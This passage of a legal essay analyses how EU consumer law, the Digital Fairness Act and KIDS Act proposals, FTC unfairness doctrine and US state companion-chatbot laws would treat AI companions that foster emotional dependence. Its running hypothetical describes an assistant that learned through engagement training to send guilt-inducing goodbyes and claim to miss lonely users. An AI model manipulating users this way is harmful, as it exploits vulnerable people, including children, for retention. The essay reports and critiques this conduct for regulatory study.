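All of this applies only to commercial practices, which the Directive defines as any act, omission, course of conduct or representation by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product.

A provider could object that its chatbot's replies are the product itself, like the dialogue in a film, which is not a commercial practice just because it keeps people watching. This objection works for much of what a chatbot writes, such as a poem or a recipe. It fails for a message that suggests a paid upgrade during an intimate conversation, because that message is plainly promotion even if the model composed it. Messages that discourage people from leaving or cancelling are closer to the upgrade message than to the poem, since they concern whether the service continues to be supplied.

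The Court attributed the wrong date to UPC even though the company never meant to give it. A provider that offers a model to customers is in much the same position, so it shouldn't matter that no employee wrote the message.

A regulator could also treat the provider's "course of conduct" as the practice, which would avoid arguments about individual replies. The practice would then be tuning an assistant on return visits and supplying the result to consumers. People at the company unquestionably did that, and it is directly connected with supply. The assistant's messages would be evidence of how the practice affects users. No court has settled the point, but this seems the safer way to frame a case, at least where the provider's records show what it optimised.

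### Is staying in a conversation a transactional decision?

The Directive's definition of a transactional decision covers decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it, dispose of it or exercise a contractual right. Deciding to cancel a companion subscription, or not to cancel it, clearly fits this definition, but sending one more message at midnight is harder to fit within it.

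The Court of Justice has interpreted the definition of a "transactional decision" broadly. Trento Sviluppo (C-281/12, 2013) concerned a laptop that a shop advertised but did not have in stock, and the Court held that the definition includes decisions directly related to a purchase, such as the decision to enter the shop. The European Commission's 2021 guidance goes further and treats continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision, but the guidance doesn't bind courts.

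The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the Directive and write this reading into law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that Article 3(3) of the proposal makes continued use of a service a transactional decision. They see this as consolidating an interpretation that had already emerged under the Directive. A company could argue instead that the Directive does not contain this rule, because otherwise the Commission would not need to add it. This argument is not very strong, since legislators often codify a reading to end disputes about it, but it might persuade a national court that is reluctant to treat a late-night chat as economic behaviour.

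The provider of a free assistant with advertising earns money from every extra minute of use, so staying has an obvious commercial side. When a subscriber has already paid for unlimited messages, each extra message costs the provider money, and the provider gains only if the habit leads to a renewal. Under the existing Directive, a regulator would be wise to connect the conversations to a decision about money. It might show, for example, that users who got guilt-inducing replies when they said goodbye cancelled less often or bought upgrades after trying to leave. If a user never pays and sees no advertising, the regulator has to rely on the Commission's reading.

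### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

Authorities normally judge a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Companies have argued that such a person would see through most tricks.

Compass Banca (C-646/22, 2024) weakened that argument. An Italian lender offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies, and the competition authority considered this aggressive because of how it framed the choice. The Court of Justice kept the usual definition of the average consumer but accepted that cognitive biases can impair even that person's decisions. The authority must still show that, in the particular circumstances, the bias is likely to affect a reasonably careful consumer enough to distort their behaviour materially. General research on loneliness or attachment would not meet this test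 without evidence about the particular chatbot.

The Court also allowed an authority that has found a practice unfair to impose a cooling-off period between signing the two contracts, unless a measure that restricts business less would work just as well. An authority could use similar reasoning to require a pause before an AI companion offers an upgrade to someone in distress.

The average consumer, even one with biases, is a poor measure of dependence that affects only a minority. In the invented example of 1,000 users, the new phrase brought back only 15 more people, all of them lonely. Under Article 5(3) of the Directive, authorities judge a practice by the average member of a clearly identifiable group if it is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the group is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The trader must have been reasonably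 able to foresee the effect on the group, but the rule can cover a provider that never thought about lonely people.

*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argues that manipulative and addictive design patterns "predictably stem" from business models that depend on engagement. If so, a provider that tunes its model on return visits can hardly claim that it could not foresee the effect on its most susceptible users. The argument fits feeds and streaks better than a particular phrase that a model happened to learn, but Article 5(3) concerns whether the provider could foresee the distortion, not whether it could predict the exact words.

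Article 5(3) does not list loneliness as a source of vulnerability. The Commission's 2021 guidance treats the list as indicative, but a court could read it literally. The Digital Fairness Act would change the test. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new wording keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any misfortune or other circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Recent bereavement would probably qualify, but a few months of ordinary loneliness might not be serious enough.

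Sibony and colleagues welcome the new test because it recognises that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, is less satisfied. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she argues that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies infer people's weaknesses from their behaviour. Her description fits chatbots particularly well, because users tell them about their weaknesses directly.

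The general clause may offer a way around the list, because the relevant person under it is the average consumer whom the practice "reaches". If training has led the assistant to say "I missed you" only to users who mention being alone, the practice reaches only those users, and the average person among them is lonely. This argument depends on evidence that the assistant treats them differently from other users.

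### The Digital Services Act and addictive design

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, has a separate rule on dark patterns. Article 25 bars online platforms from building or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. The rule does not depend on the platform's state of mind or on how much harm results, so on its face it would suit unplanned dependence very well.

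Standalone chatbots mostly fall outside Article 25, which covers online platforms. An online platform stores information that users provide and disseminates it to the public at their request, whereas conversations with ChatGPT or Replika are private. Character.AI, where people publish characters for others to use, may be a platform for at least that part of its service. Some chatbots include a search engine, but Article 25 doesn't apply to search engines. It also exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, which could include some companion apps.

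Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law covers. In theory, this exclusion leaves little gap for social platforms. If staying online is a transactional decision, the Directive applies, and if it isn't, Article 25 may apply instead. But Article 25 doesn't cover a private chatbot, so a narrow reading of "transactional decision" could leave it outside both laws.

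The European Commission's proceedings on addictive design rely on the stricter duties of very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok, which could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover, called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. The Commission later reached a preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook, and Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* mentions the Commission's particular concern for children and vulnerable adults.

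*Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission also criticised TikTok's recommendation system in November 2026. The Commission is also examining addictive design at Snapchat. Preliminary findings are accusations that the companies can still answer, so the findings do not yet establish what the law requires.

The TikTok case is a useful comparison because a recommendation system also learns what keeps people watching without anyone choosing each video. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the case by saying that platforms are "responsible for the effects they can have on their users". That is close to an effect test, but it depends on duties that apply to very large platforms and search engines, and most companion apps are neither.

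### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

In October 2024 the European Commission published a Fitness Check, an evaluation of how well the Directive and two other consumer laws had worked between 2017 and 2023. It found all three still necessary but with gaps and legal uncertainties. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists dark patterns, addictive design and personalised targeting of people's vulnerabilities among the main problems. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that national authorities interpreted the rules differently and that the framework predates the "data and attention economy". The proposal also mentions risks to consumers' mental and physical wellbeing as well as their economic interests, which suits cases of dependence better than the purely economic language of the 2005 Directive.

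The proposal has two provisions that could apply to companions. The first is Article 10(1), a general ban on interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface, whether or not it runs a platform. This would close the gap for standalone chatbots. The word "likely" also makes the ban an effect test. A provider might still dispute whether an interface includes what a model writes or only the buttons and menus around it.

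Article 17 deals with addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act, the Commission's September proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 treats "certain AI interactions" as a possible cause of compulsive or excessive use, alongside more familiar features such as autoplay, endless feeds and streaks. Providers would have to let users switch such features off. The Commission could add features later without a new law.

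Article 17 appears to require only that compulsive use be foreseeable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, summarises the duty as covering features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". On that reading, a company could not escape the duty by showing that nobody had designed the feature for that purpose.

Autoplay is a separate piece of software, so an off switch for it is easy to imagine, but an assistant's hurt tone is part of how the model responds and may appear only in some conversations with some people. To offer a switch, the provider would first have to discover the behaviour, then train or instruct the assistant to respond without it. A provider in version A is unaware of the pattern, so it could not offer a switch. The duty would work only if providers also had to look for such behaviour, or if authorities treated a failure to look as a failure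 to foresee.

Many critics object that Article 17 leaves users to turn features off themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable attention-maximising features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Virkkunen argued that many adults like such features, for example streaks in language-learning apps. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, predicts a new "stupid cookie banner". The criticism is especially strong for emotional dependence, since a person who can't bear to say goodnight to an AI companion is unlikely to open the settings and make it colder. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the law to make clear that providing an off switch is no defence if the feature is manipulative.

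Other critics, such as the American technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), reject the whole category. ITIF argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could include books and television. It is right that these words need clearer limits. *Addictive online design* (2026), a report from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, also discusses gaps in the evidence and points of debate. But consumer law can regulate pressure on users without a diagnosis of addiction, and a chatbot, unlike a book or a television show, can respond when a user tries to leave.

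The proposal would also strengthen enforcement. Any breach of its new digital rules, including Articles 10 and 17, would automatically count as unfair. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digitalregeln* that the Digital Services Act and the KIDS Act take precedence where their rules overlap with the proposal's. This precedence matters less for private chatbots, which the Digital Services Act mostly does not cover.

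None of this is law yet. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to negotiate the text, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Until then, authorities have to work with the Directive.

### Unfairness and deception in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Unfairness and deception are separate tests, and the FTC can win a case by proving either one.

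Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The statute doesn't mention intent. In Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC (1988), an appeals court upheld a finding of unfairness against a pest-control company that had raised the fees on its supposedly fixed-price lifetime contracts, even though the company claimed it had acted in good faith.

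Unlike the EU Directive, this test requires injury. The FTC's 1980 policy statement accepts financial loss, risks to health or safety, and small harms to many people, but warns that emotional impact will not ordinarily be enough. Evidence of lost sleep, worsening depression or months of unwanted subscription fees is therefore more useful to the FTC than evidence that users feel attached. Lost time may also count. In 2016 a federal court accepted that the hours parents spent seeking refunds for their children's in-app purchases from Amazon were part of the injury. But those parents got nothing in return for their time, whereas people who spend time chatting with an AI companion usually enjoy at least some of it.

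Deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect their choices about the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was injured. If a practice targets a particular group, the FTC judges it by its effect on a reasonable member of that group, which is roughly the American counterpart of the vulnerable consumer.

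The FTC has treated simulated affection as deception before. In 2014 it settled with JDI Dating, whose websites sent new members messages from computer-generated profiles so that they would pay to reply. Those members thought a real person was interested in them. Most users of an AI companion know they are talking to software, so "I missed you" is less likely to make them think they are talking to a person. It could still mislead some users into thinking the system has feelings, or conceal that the company keeps the phrase because it increases retention. A claim about feelings is more promising when the users are children or people in a mental health crisis. A claim about the concealed reason would require the FTC to show that knowing it would have changed what users did.

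### Can people reasonably avoid a product they enjoy?

For companion apps, the hardest part of the unfairness test is whether users can avoid the injury. Users choose the app and can delete it, and many enjoy it. The FTC normally expects consumers to make such choices for themselves.

Choosing a product is different from choosing its hidden risks, however. In International Harvester (1984), the FTC considered tractors whose hot fuel could spray out when the driver opened the tank. Drivers had instructions not to open a hot tank, but the company had not adequately explained the danger. The FTC found that drivers could not reasonably avoid the injury, because they needed to know why the precaution was necessary as well as what it was. Similarly, someone who installs a companion app knows how to close it but may not know that training has made its goodbyes harder to resist.

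The argument is stronger because people choose the app before they are attached to it, and by the time the injury appears, the attachment may have impaired their ability to leave. If the practice is a message that makes leaving harder, it would be odd to reply that users could simply leave. The FTC's 1980 statement similarly describes unfairness cases as ones in which a seller creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to consumers' free decisions.

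The provider has a stronger defence if it warns users clearly, offers an effective way to turn off emotional messages, and suggests a break after a long session. An adult who understood the warning and ignored it could probably have avoided the injury. A warning in the terms of service would count for much less. If most dependent users were cutting back successfully without help, that would also suggest they could avoid the injury.

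The FTC must also weigh the benefits, and the result will often depend on how it defines the practice. A case against AI companionship as a whole would probably fail because it comforts many people. A goodbye that makes users feel guilty for leaving adds very little to that comfort. If the provider can remove the goodbye and keep the warm conversation, the conversation's benefits shouldn't count in the goodbye's favour. Those benefits will be harder to discount when training has made the whole personality clingy, because the provider may not be able to remove the harmful part without losing some of what users value.

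### The Replika complaint and action so far

In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, three American advocacy groups, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They accused its maker, Luka, of misrepresenting research on the app's benefits and using fake testimonials. They also argued that Luka designed Replika to make users emotionally dependent, for example by having it send intimate messages very early in the relationship and promote paid features during emotionally or sexually charged conversations.

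The advertising allegations fit the deception test well because the FTC can compare a claim about a study with the study itself. The dependence allegation is harder to prove because it must meet every condition for unfairness and includes a charge of deliberate design. A complaint about a general assistant that learned the same habits could not include that charge, but the law does not require it.

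The complaint does not appear to have led to an FTC case against Replika. The FTC's main known step on AI companions came in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to provide information without accusing them of wrongdoing. American law on unfair practices therefore has no ruling on dependence on a chatbot.

States have gone further against social media companies, using their consumer protection laws and others. *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* (Parsons, 2026) describes Meta's settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, who claimed that the company knowingly hooked children on Facebook and Instagram. The size of the settlement shows that such claims can seriously threaten a company, but not how a court would have ruled. The word "knowingly" suggests that enforcers still prefer to allege knowledge even where the law may not require it.

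### How the three providers would fare

The unaware provider in version A is more exposed under the EU Directive than under the AI Act. If the goodbyes put undue pressure on users, or the claims to miss them are misleading, an authority can order the provider to stop, however careful the provider was. Care is a defence only under the general clause, although it may also reduce a fine.

In version B, the provider has seen the pattern and done nothing. Its knowledge makes a breach of professional diligence much easier to prove. It also allows a second argument, because under Article 9 of the Directive, exploiting a serious misfortune "of which the trader is aware" counts against the trader. If the monitoring showed staff that bereaved users were staying longer, the provider was clearly aware. In version A, a grieving user may have told the assistant about the death, but no employee has read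 the conversation. A regulator could argue that the provider's system had the information, but it is doubtful that a court would call this awareness.

In version C, the provider keeps the pattern because retention has risen. Its own test results may be the best evidence of distortion. If users who received the hurt goodbyes renewed more often than comparable users who did not receive them, the provider has already measured the change in transactional decisions that the regulator needs to prove. The provider could still argue that the first group renewed because they liked the warmer assistant, so the regulator would have to distinguish the effect of pressure from the effect of enjoyment.

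In the United States, the FTC has to prove the same injury or deception in all three versions, and if it succeeds it can order any of the providers to stop. The provider's state of mind mainly affects whether it has to pay. After winning an administrative order, the FTC can ask a court to order compensation for consumers only if a reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Civil penalties generally require an earlier order, or a breach of a rule or precedent that the company knew or should have known about. Version C might meet the condition for compensation if the company knew that the goodbyes worked by making lonely people feel guilty. In version A, the FTC could probably obtain little more than a change in the assistant's behaviour.

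## Children's and companion-chatbot laws that name dependence

A regulator using consumer law against dependence has to present the dependence as something else, such as a distorted purchase or an injury. Newer laws address dependence more directly, mainly to protect children. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, noted that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions. On 17 September, the European Commission proposed rules for them as part of the KIDS Act (COM(2026) 681).

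The proposal would generally bar children under 13 from having their own social media accounts and require those aged 13 and 14 to use limited accounts supervised by a parent. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, notes that the Commission would instead regulate how chatbots behave towards children, without setting a minimum age for using them. The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* reports that members of its consumer protection committee called for stricter limits, with a minimum age of 16 for both social media and AI companions unless parents consent.

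### What Article 14 would require

Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Providers of both have the same duties, so it hardly matters whether ChatGPT counts as a companion. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties apply unless the provider has used age assurance to establish that a user is over 18. A provider that never checks its users' ages would have to treat all of them as children.

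Roeingh describes four main duties:

- Providers must avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a chatbot may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- Providers must assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises are exempt from the monitoring.
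- A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game may not start automatically or appear prominently. The service may not encourage minors to use it, and opting out must be easy.

Because Article 14 uses the word "likely", a provider can breach it without intending to make children dependent. Article 9, the corresponding rule for social media, covers designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive use, so it mentions intention but does not require it. Article 14 does not mention intention. The phrase "system behaviours" also helps with dependence that no one designed, because it covers a hurt reply to "goodnight" even if nobody would call that reply a design feature. In the running example, the assistant learned to tell lonely users that it missed them. If that behaviour is likely to make children dependent, the unaware provider in version A breaches Article 14, and so does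 the provider in version C.

### What counts as a likely dependency

The proposal does not define emotional dependency. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, promises always to be there and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but over months the child may come to rely more on the companion and less on other people. He sees a grey area where regular use turns into reliance, for example when the chatbot acts upset when the user says goodbye or presents itself as irreplaceable. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

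If strong attachment counted as dependence, almost any successful companion chatbot would break the rule. Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not ban emotional engagement, which favours a stricter definition that also requires damage to other parts of the child's life. But an authority would then have to predict harm as well as attachment, which would bring back some of the difficulty that the word "likely" seemed to remove.

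The word "likely" creates another ambiguity. Suppose a phrase makes 5 out of every 1,000 children dependent. It is unlikely to make any particular child dependent, but if a service used it with a million children, about 5,000 would become dependent. A provider would argue that "likely" refers to the typical child. The plural "dependencies" slightly favors the other reading, that some children are likely to become dependent. So does the purpose of protecting children, some of whom are much more vulnerable than others. Legislators could settle this in a sentence, which would probably affect more cases than a long definition of dependency.

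Roeingh also criticises Article 14 for not expressly addressing training, although training can produce the behaviours it covers. This omission matters less for liability than for prevention, because an authority could act against a learned behaviour without proving where it came from. But the article does not expressly stop a provider from training on session length or return visits, removing the hurt goodbyes after a complaint, and then training on the same target again. The next version might learn a behaviour that authorities have not yet noticed.

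The duties to assess and monitor could partly make up for this. A provider in version A that never checked for risks would already be in breach of them, and one that did check would probably discover the pattern and move into version B. Providers of small companion apps, however, could lawfully stop checking after release, even though the ban on behaviour likely to create dependencies would still apply to them.

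### A chatbot that forgets

The limit on memory restricts a feature that makes a relationship with a chatbot feel continuous. According to Recital 32, which Roeingh cites, persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Without memory of yesterday's conversation, a chatbot cannot say "I missed you" in response to loneliness a child expressed then, but it can still respond to loneliness the child mentions today.

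It can also be dangerous for a chatbot to lack access to earlier conversations, for example if a child disclosed suicidal thoughts the night before. The safety exception allows the chatbot to use that disclosure, but how much further it extends is less clear. Dependence develops over weeks, so a provider must compare a child's conversations over time to detect it. The exception should cover such comparisons, provided the provider does not use the results to personalise the companion.

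### Enforcement and the burden of proof

The AI Office and national authorities would enforce the chatbot rules, dividing the work as they do under the AI Act. Galissaire adds that one product could fall under the KIDS Act, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and consumer law at the same time, which makes coordination important.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the proposal was "reversing the burden of proof" so that platforms would have to show they are safe by design. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, describes the reversal as applying to very large online platforms, which would have to submit compliance plans and have new products audited independently. Investigations would take no more than 90 days, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide revenue. A standalone companion chatbot is usually not a very large platform, so an authority would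 probably still have to prove that it makes children dependent.

The proposal is at an early stage. The European Commission set a deadline of 26 November 2026 for public feedback, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. It will pass a summary of the feedback to the Parliament and the Council, which can both change the text. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the chatbot rules but recommends changing Article 14 and related provisions so that the protections are clearly defined and independently verified.

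### Twelve American laws

American states have moved faster. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws that states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

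All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to respond when someone mentions suicide or self-harm. These duties may save lives, but they do little about dependence. A user can know that a companion is software, receive a crisis line number, and still be unable to stop talking to the companion. The laws differ much more on dependence, and a few words in each determine how much it covers.

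New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, defines a companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". A general assistant that became affectionate in training might fall outside this definition, because nobody designed it for that. California's SB 243 instead covers a chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which is a test of what the system can do. Five states, including Colorado and Connecticut, go further and cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation.

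But the duties SB 243 attaches to its wide definition are fairly narrow. When an operator "knows" a user "is a minor", it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take "reasonable measures to prevent" sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct. Legislators removed a provision that would have required reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use. A Fudan University report discusses "subtractive revision" of the California and New York bills in the context of bargaining between the industry and regulators. The enacted version does not prohibit an assistant from sounding hurt when a user leaves for bed.

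Washington's law applies the same standard to dependence, requiring operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor. The law's examples include simulated loneliness or guilt when someone wants to end a conversation, which closely matches the learned goodbye. Another example is excessive praise, but only if it is designed to foster attachment or prolong use. A provider could therefore argue that flattery learned in training was not designed for either purpose, but this defence would not work for the goodbye.

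Oregon is also one of many states that generally require companies to take "reasonable measures" to protect minors. Tobey and colleagues list preventing manipulative engagement and emotional dependency among the usual aims of these measures. Oregon's law also requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when deciding how their chatbots should respond to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. It does not extend that clinical standard to dependence, although judging whether a teenager's reliance on a chatbot has become harmful may require just as much expertise.

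A duty to take reasonable measures resembles a negligence standard. In version A, a provider breaches the duty if it did too little to discover the pattern, but not if it tested carefully and missed it. A breach is easier to establish in versions B and C, because ignoring a known pattern is hard to defend as reasonable.

Connecticut's law forbids a company to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A language model is capable of almost any conversation if a user tries hard enough, so a literal reading could keep most chatbots away from children. Courts will probably expect a realistic chance that the harmful interaction will occur in ordinary use.

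The knowledge these laws require is mostly about the user's age. Most apply their rules for children when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. A company can therefore be liable without knowing what its assistant has learned to do. It can also avoid liability if it had no reason to think the user was a child. Of the twelve, only Colorado and Georgia also require reasonable efforts to estimate age, and Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit features justifies it.

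### New York's list of unsafe features

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second and much stricter law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers nearly all chatbots that hold an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for tools that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as customer service. It lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features", several of which describe the ways in which an assistant might make someone dependent:

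- suggesting that it is alive or has human emotions
- implying that it has a personal relationship with the user
- making "emotional appeals"
- engaging in "flattery or sycophancy"
- asking unsolicited questions about the user's emotions
- encouraging the user to keep secrets or withdraw from other people.

The list does not include emotional dependence as such, which makes the law easier to enforce. The state's attorney general has to show that the assistant told a child it missed them, which a transcript can prove. The attorney general does not have to show that the child became dependent, that the phrase caused it or that anyone at the company knew. The law therefore covers versions A and C equally.

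The law defines unsafe features as "design features" that generate such outputs, so a provider could argue that a habit picked up in training doesn't count. This argument has some basis in the text, but it is weak. Language models learn nearly all their conversational habits in training, so this interpretation would leave much of the list with nothing to prohibit.

The item that mentions optimisation, by contrast, is hard to apply, because it covers outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company without guardrails against dependence could argue that its assistant had nothing to override. Accepting that argument would reward less careful companies, though they would usually still be liable under the items on emotion and flattery.

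The law also restricts chatbots' memory more severely than the KIDS Act would. A chatbot may not use personal or health information that a child gave it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. The state's earlier law still requires a response to suicidal statements, but because the memory provision has no safety exception, a chatbot interpreting an ambiguous message in the morning might have to ignore what the child said about suicide the night before. This seems to be a drafting mistake, which the attorney general could try to address through regulations.

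The statute defines a "covered minor" as a user who the operator has "actual knowledge" is under 18. Companies can't avoid liability simply by not asking users' ages, because the law allows these features only if the operator lacks that knowledge and has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. A self-declared age counts only when users say they are minors. An adult who wants a flattering companion will therefore have to prove their age first, and the company must offer at least one method that preserves anonymity or does not require official identification.

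The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with compensation, profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on them. A company whose assistant says "I missed you" to thousands of children could owe a very large sum, even if a court doesn't treat every message as a separate violation.

The following comparison assumes that the users are children and that the company knows it.

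| Law | What counts | A: unaware | B: aware, does nothing | C: keeps it for retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 and New York's first law | Disclosure and crisis protocols, plus break reminders | No | No | No |
| Washington and Oregon | "Reasonable measures" against manipulation | If it took too little care | Yes | Yes |
| Connecticut | "Reasonably foreseeable" harmful interactions | If foreseeable and on the statute's list | If on the list | If on the list |
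| New York's 2026 law | The chatbot's outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Addictive feeds and free speech

New York and California had already regulated social media feeds in 2024. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976 both restrict "addictive feeds", which select or rank posts using information about the user, and require parental consent before a company provides them to a minor. Legislators judged personalisation risky enough to regulate on its own, so neither law requires proof that a feed addicts anyone or that its maker wanted it to. Both laws concern posts that users generate or share, so they do not cover private conversations with a chatbot. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that Hochul presented the chatbot law as building on the feed law.

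NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, challenged SB 976 on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let most of the law stand. It held that whether a personalised feed counts as expression depends on the facts about each algorithm, and that NetChoice had not shown the feed rule was unconstitutional in enough cases to block it entirely. The court did block a rule that hid the number of likes from children by default, because it singled out particular content.

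New York's chatbot law looks more like the rule on likes than the rule on feeds, because it prohibits an assistant from expressing "personal opinions" or flattering a child, and a court has to read what the assistant said to decide whether it broke the law. If a court treats those words as protected speech, the state will probably have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied this demanding test in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed correlation and did not prove that the games made children aggressive. New York's attorney general may therefore need evidence of dependence to defend the statute, even though an ordinary enforcement case may not require it.

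The state could reply that a chatbot's output is not the company's speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive when the platform applied its own standards. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to what users do are also expressive. A model that learned to say "I missed you" from ratings and return visits has something in common with such a feed. A company that says nobody designed this behaviour would then find it hard to argue that the state is suppressing its message.

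Users also have a right to receive speech, though, and this right does not depend on what the company intended. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal trial judge declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage, but allowed the company to rely on its users' rights. A state law that limits how long a company keeps personal data, or requires break reminders, is therefore more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than one that bans a chatbot from expressing an opinion.

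### Listing features or assessing risk

The Addictive Design Act, which Representative Becca Balint introduced in Congress in July 2026, would regulate dependence by banning specific features for minors. According to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026), these include typing bubbles, avatars, stored personal information from earlier conversations, impersonation of a real person, and conversations longer than two hours. A company would face a penalty of up to $5,000 for each affected minor.

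Anyone can check whether an app has typing bubbles, so a list like this is easy to enforce. But most of the listed features are deliberately built parts of the interface or product. A company could remove the typing bubbles and avatar, stop every conversation after 119 minutes, and still keep an assistant that has learned to sound abandoned. The bill also refers more generally to features known to increase unhealthy attachment. That could cover the assistant's behaviour, but it would be hard to show that a phrase nobody has studied is "known" to have this effect.

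A list can describe behaviour instead of software, as New York's does. Public Citizen's *Model State Law* similarly restricts "companionship nudging" (prompting a user to return for emotional support). Such a list covers learned behaviour, but only the kinds its drafters thought of. In the experiment at Meta, training for heart reactions made an assistant say "bye" too often, and hardly anyone would have listed that in advance.

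The alternative is to make companies look for risks themselves. The SAFE KIDS Act, whose text the US Senate published in June 2026, would require child safety by design, parental settings and independent audits. California took this approach in September 2026. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the new Californian law requires developers to assess a model's risk to children, show how they tried to eliminate it, and submit to an independent audit. A duty to assess can cover habits that no legislator predicted, and it creates records of what a company knew. Besides requiring assessments, California's package limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

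An assessment can miss dependence if its method is poor. A company that relies on a short questionnaire a week after release may honestly find none. Auditors also need to know what to look for, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure dependence. It seems best to combine a ban on a short list of clearly unacceptable behaviours, such as making a child feel guilty for leaving, with a duty to test whether other behaviours cause dependence.

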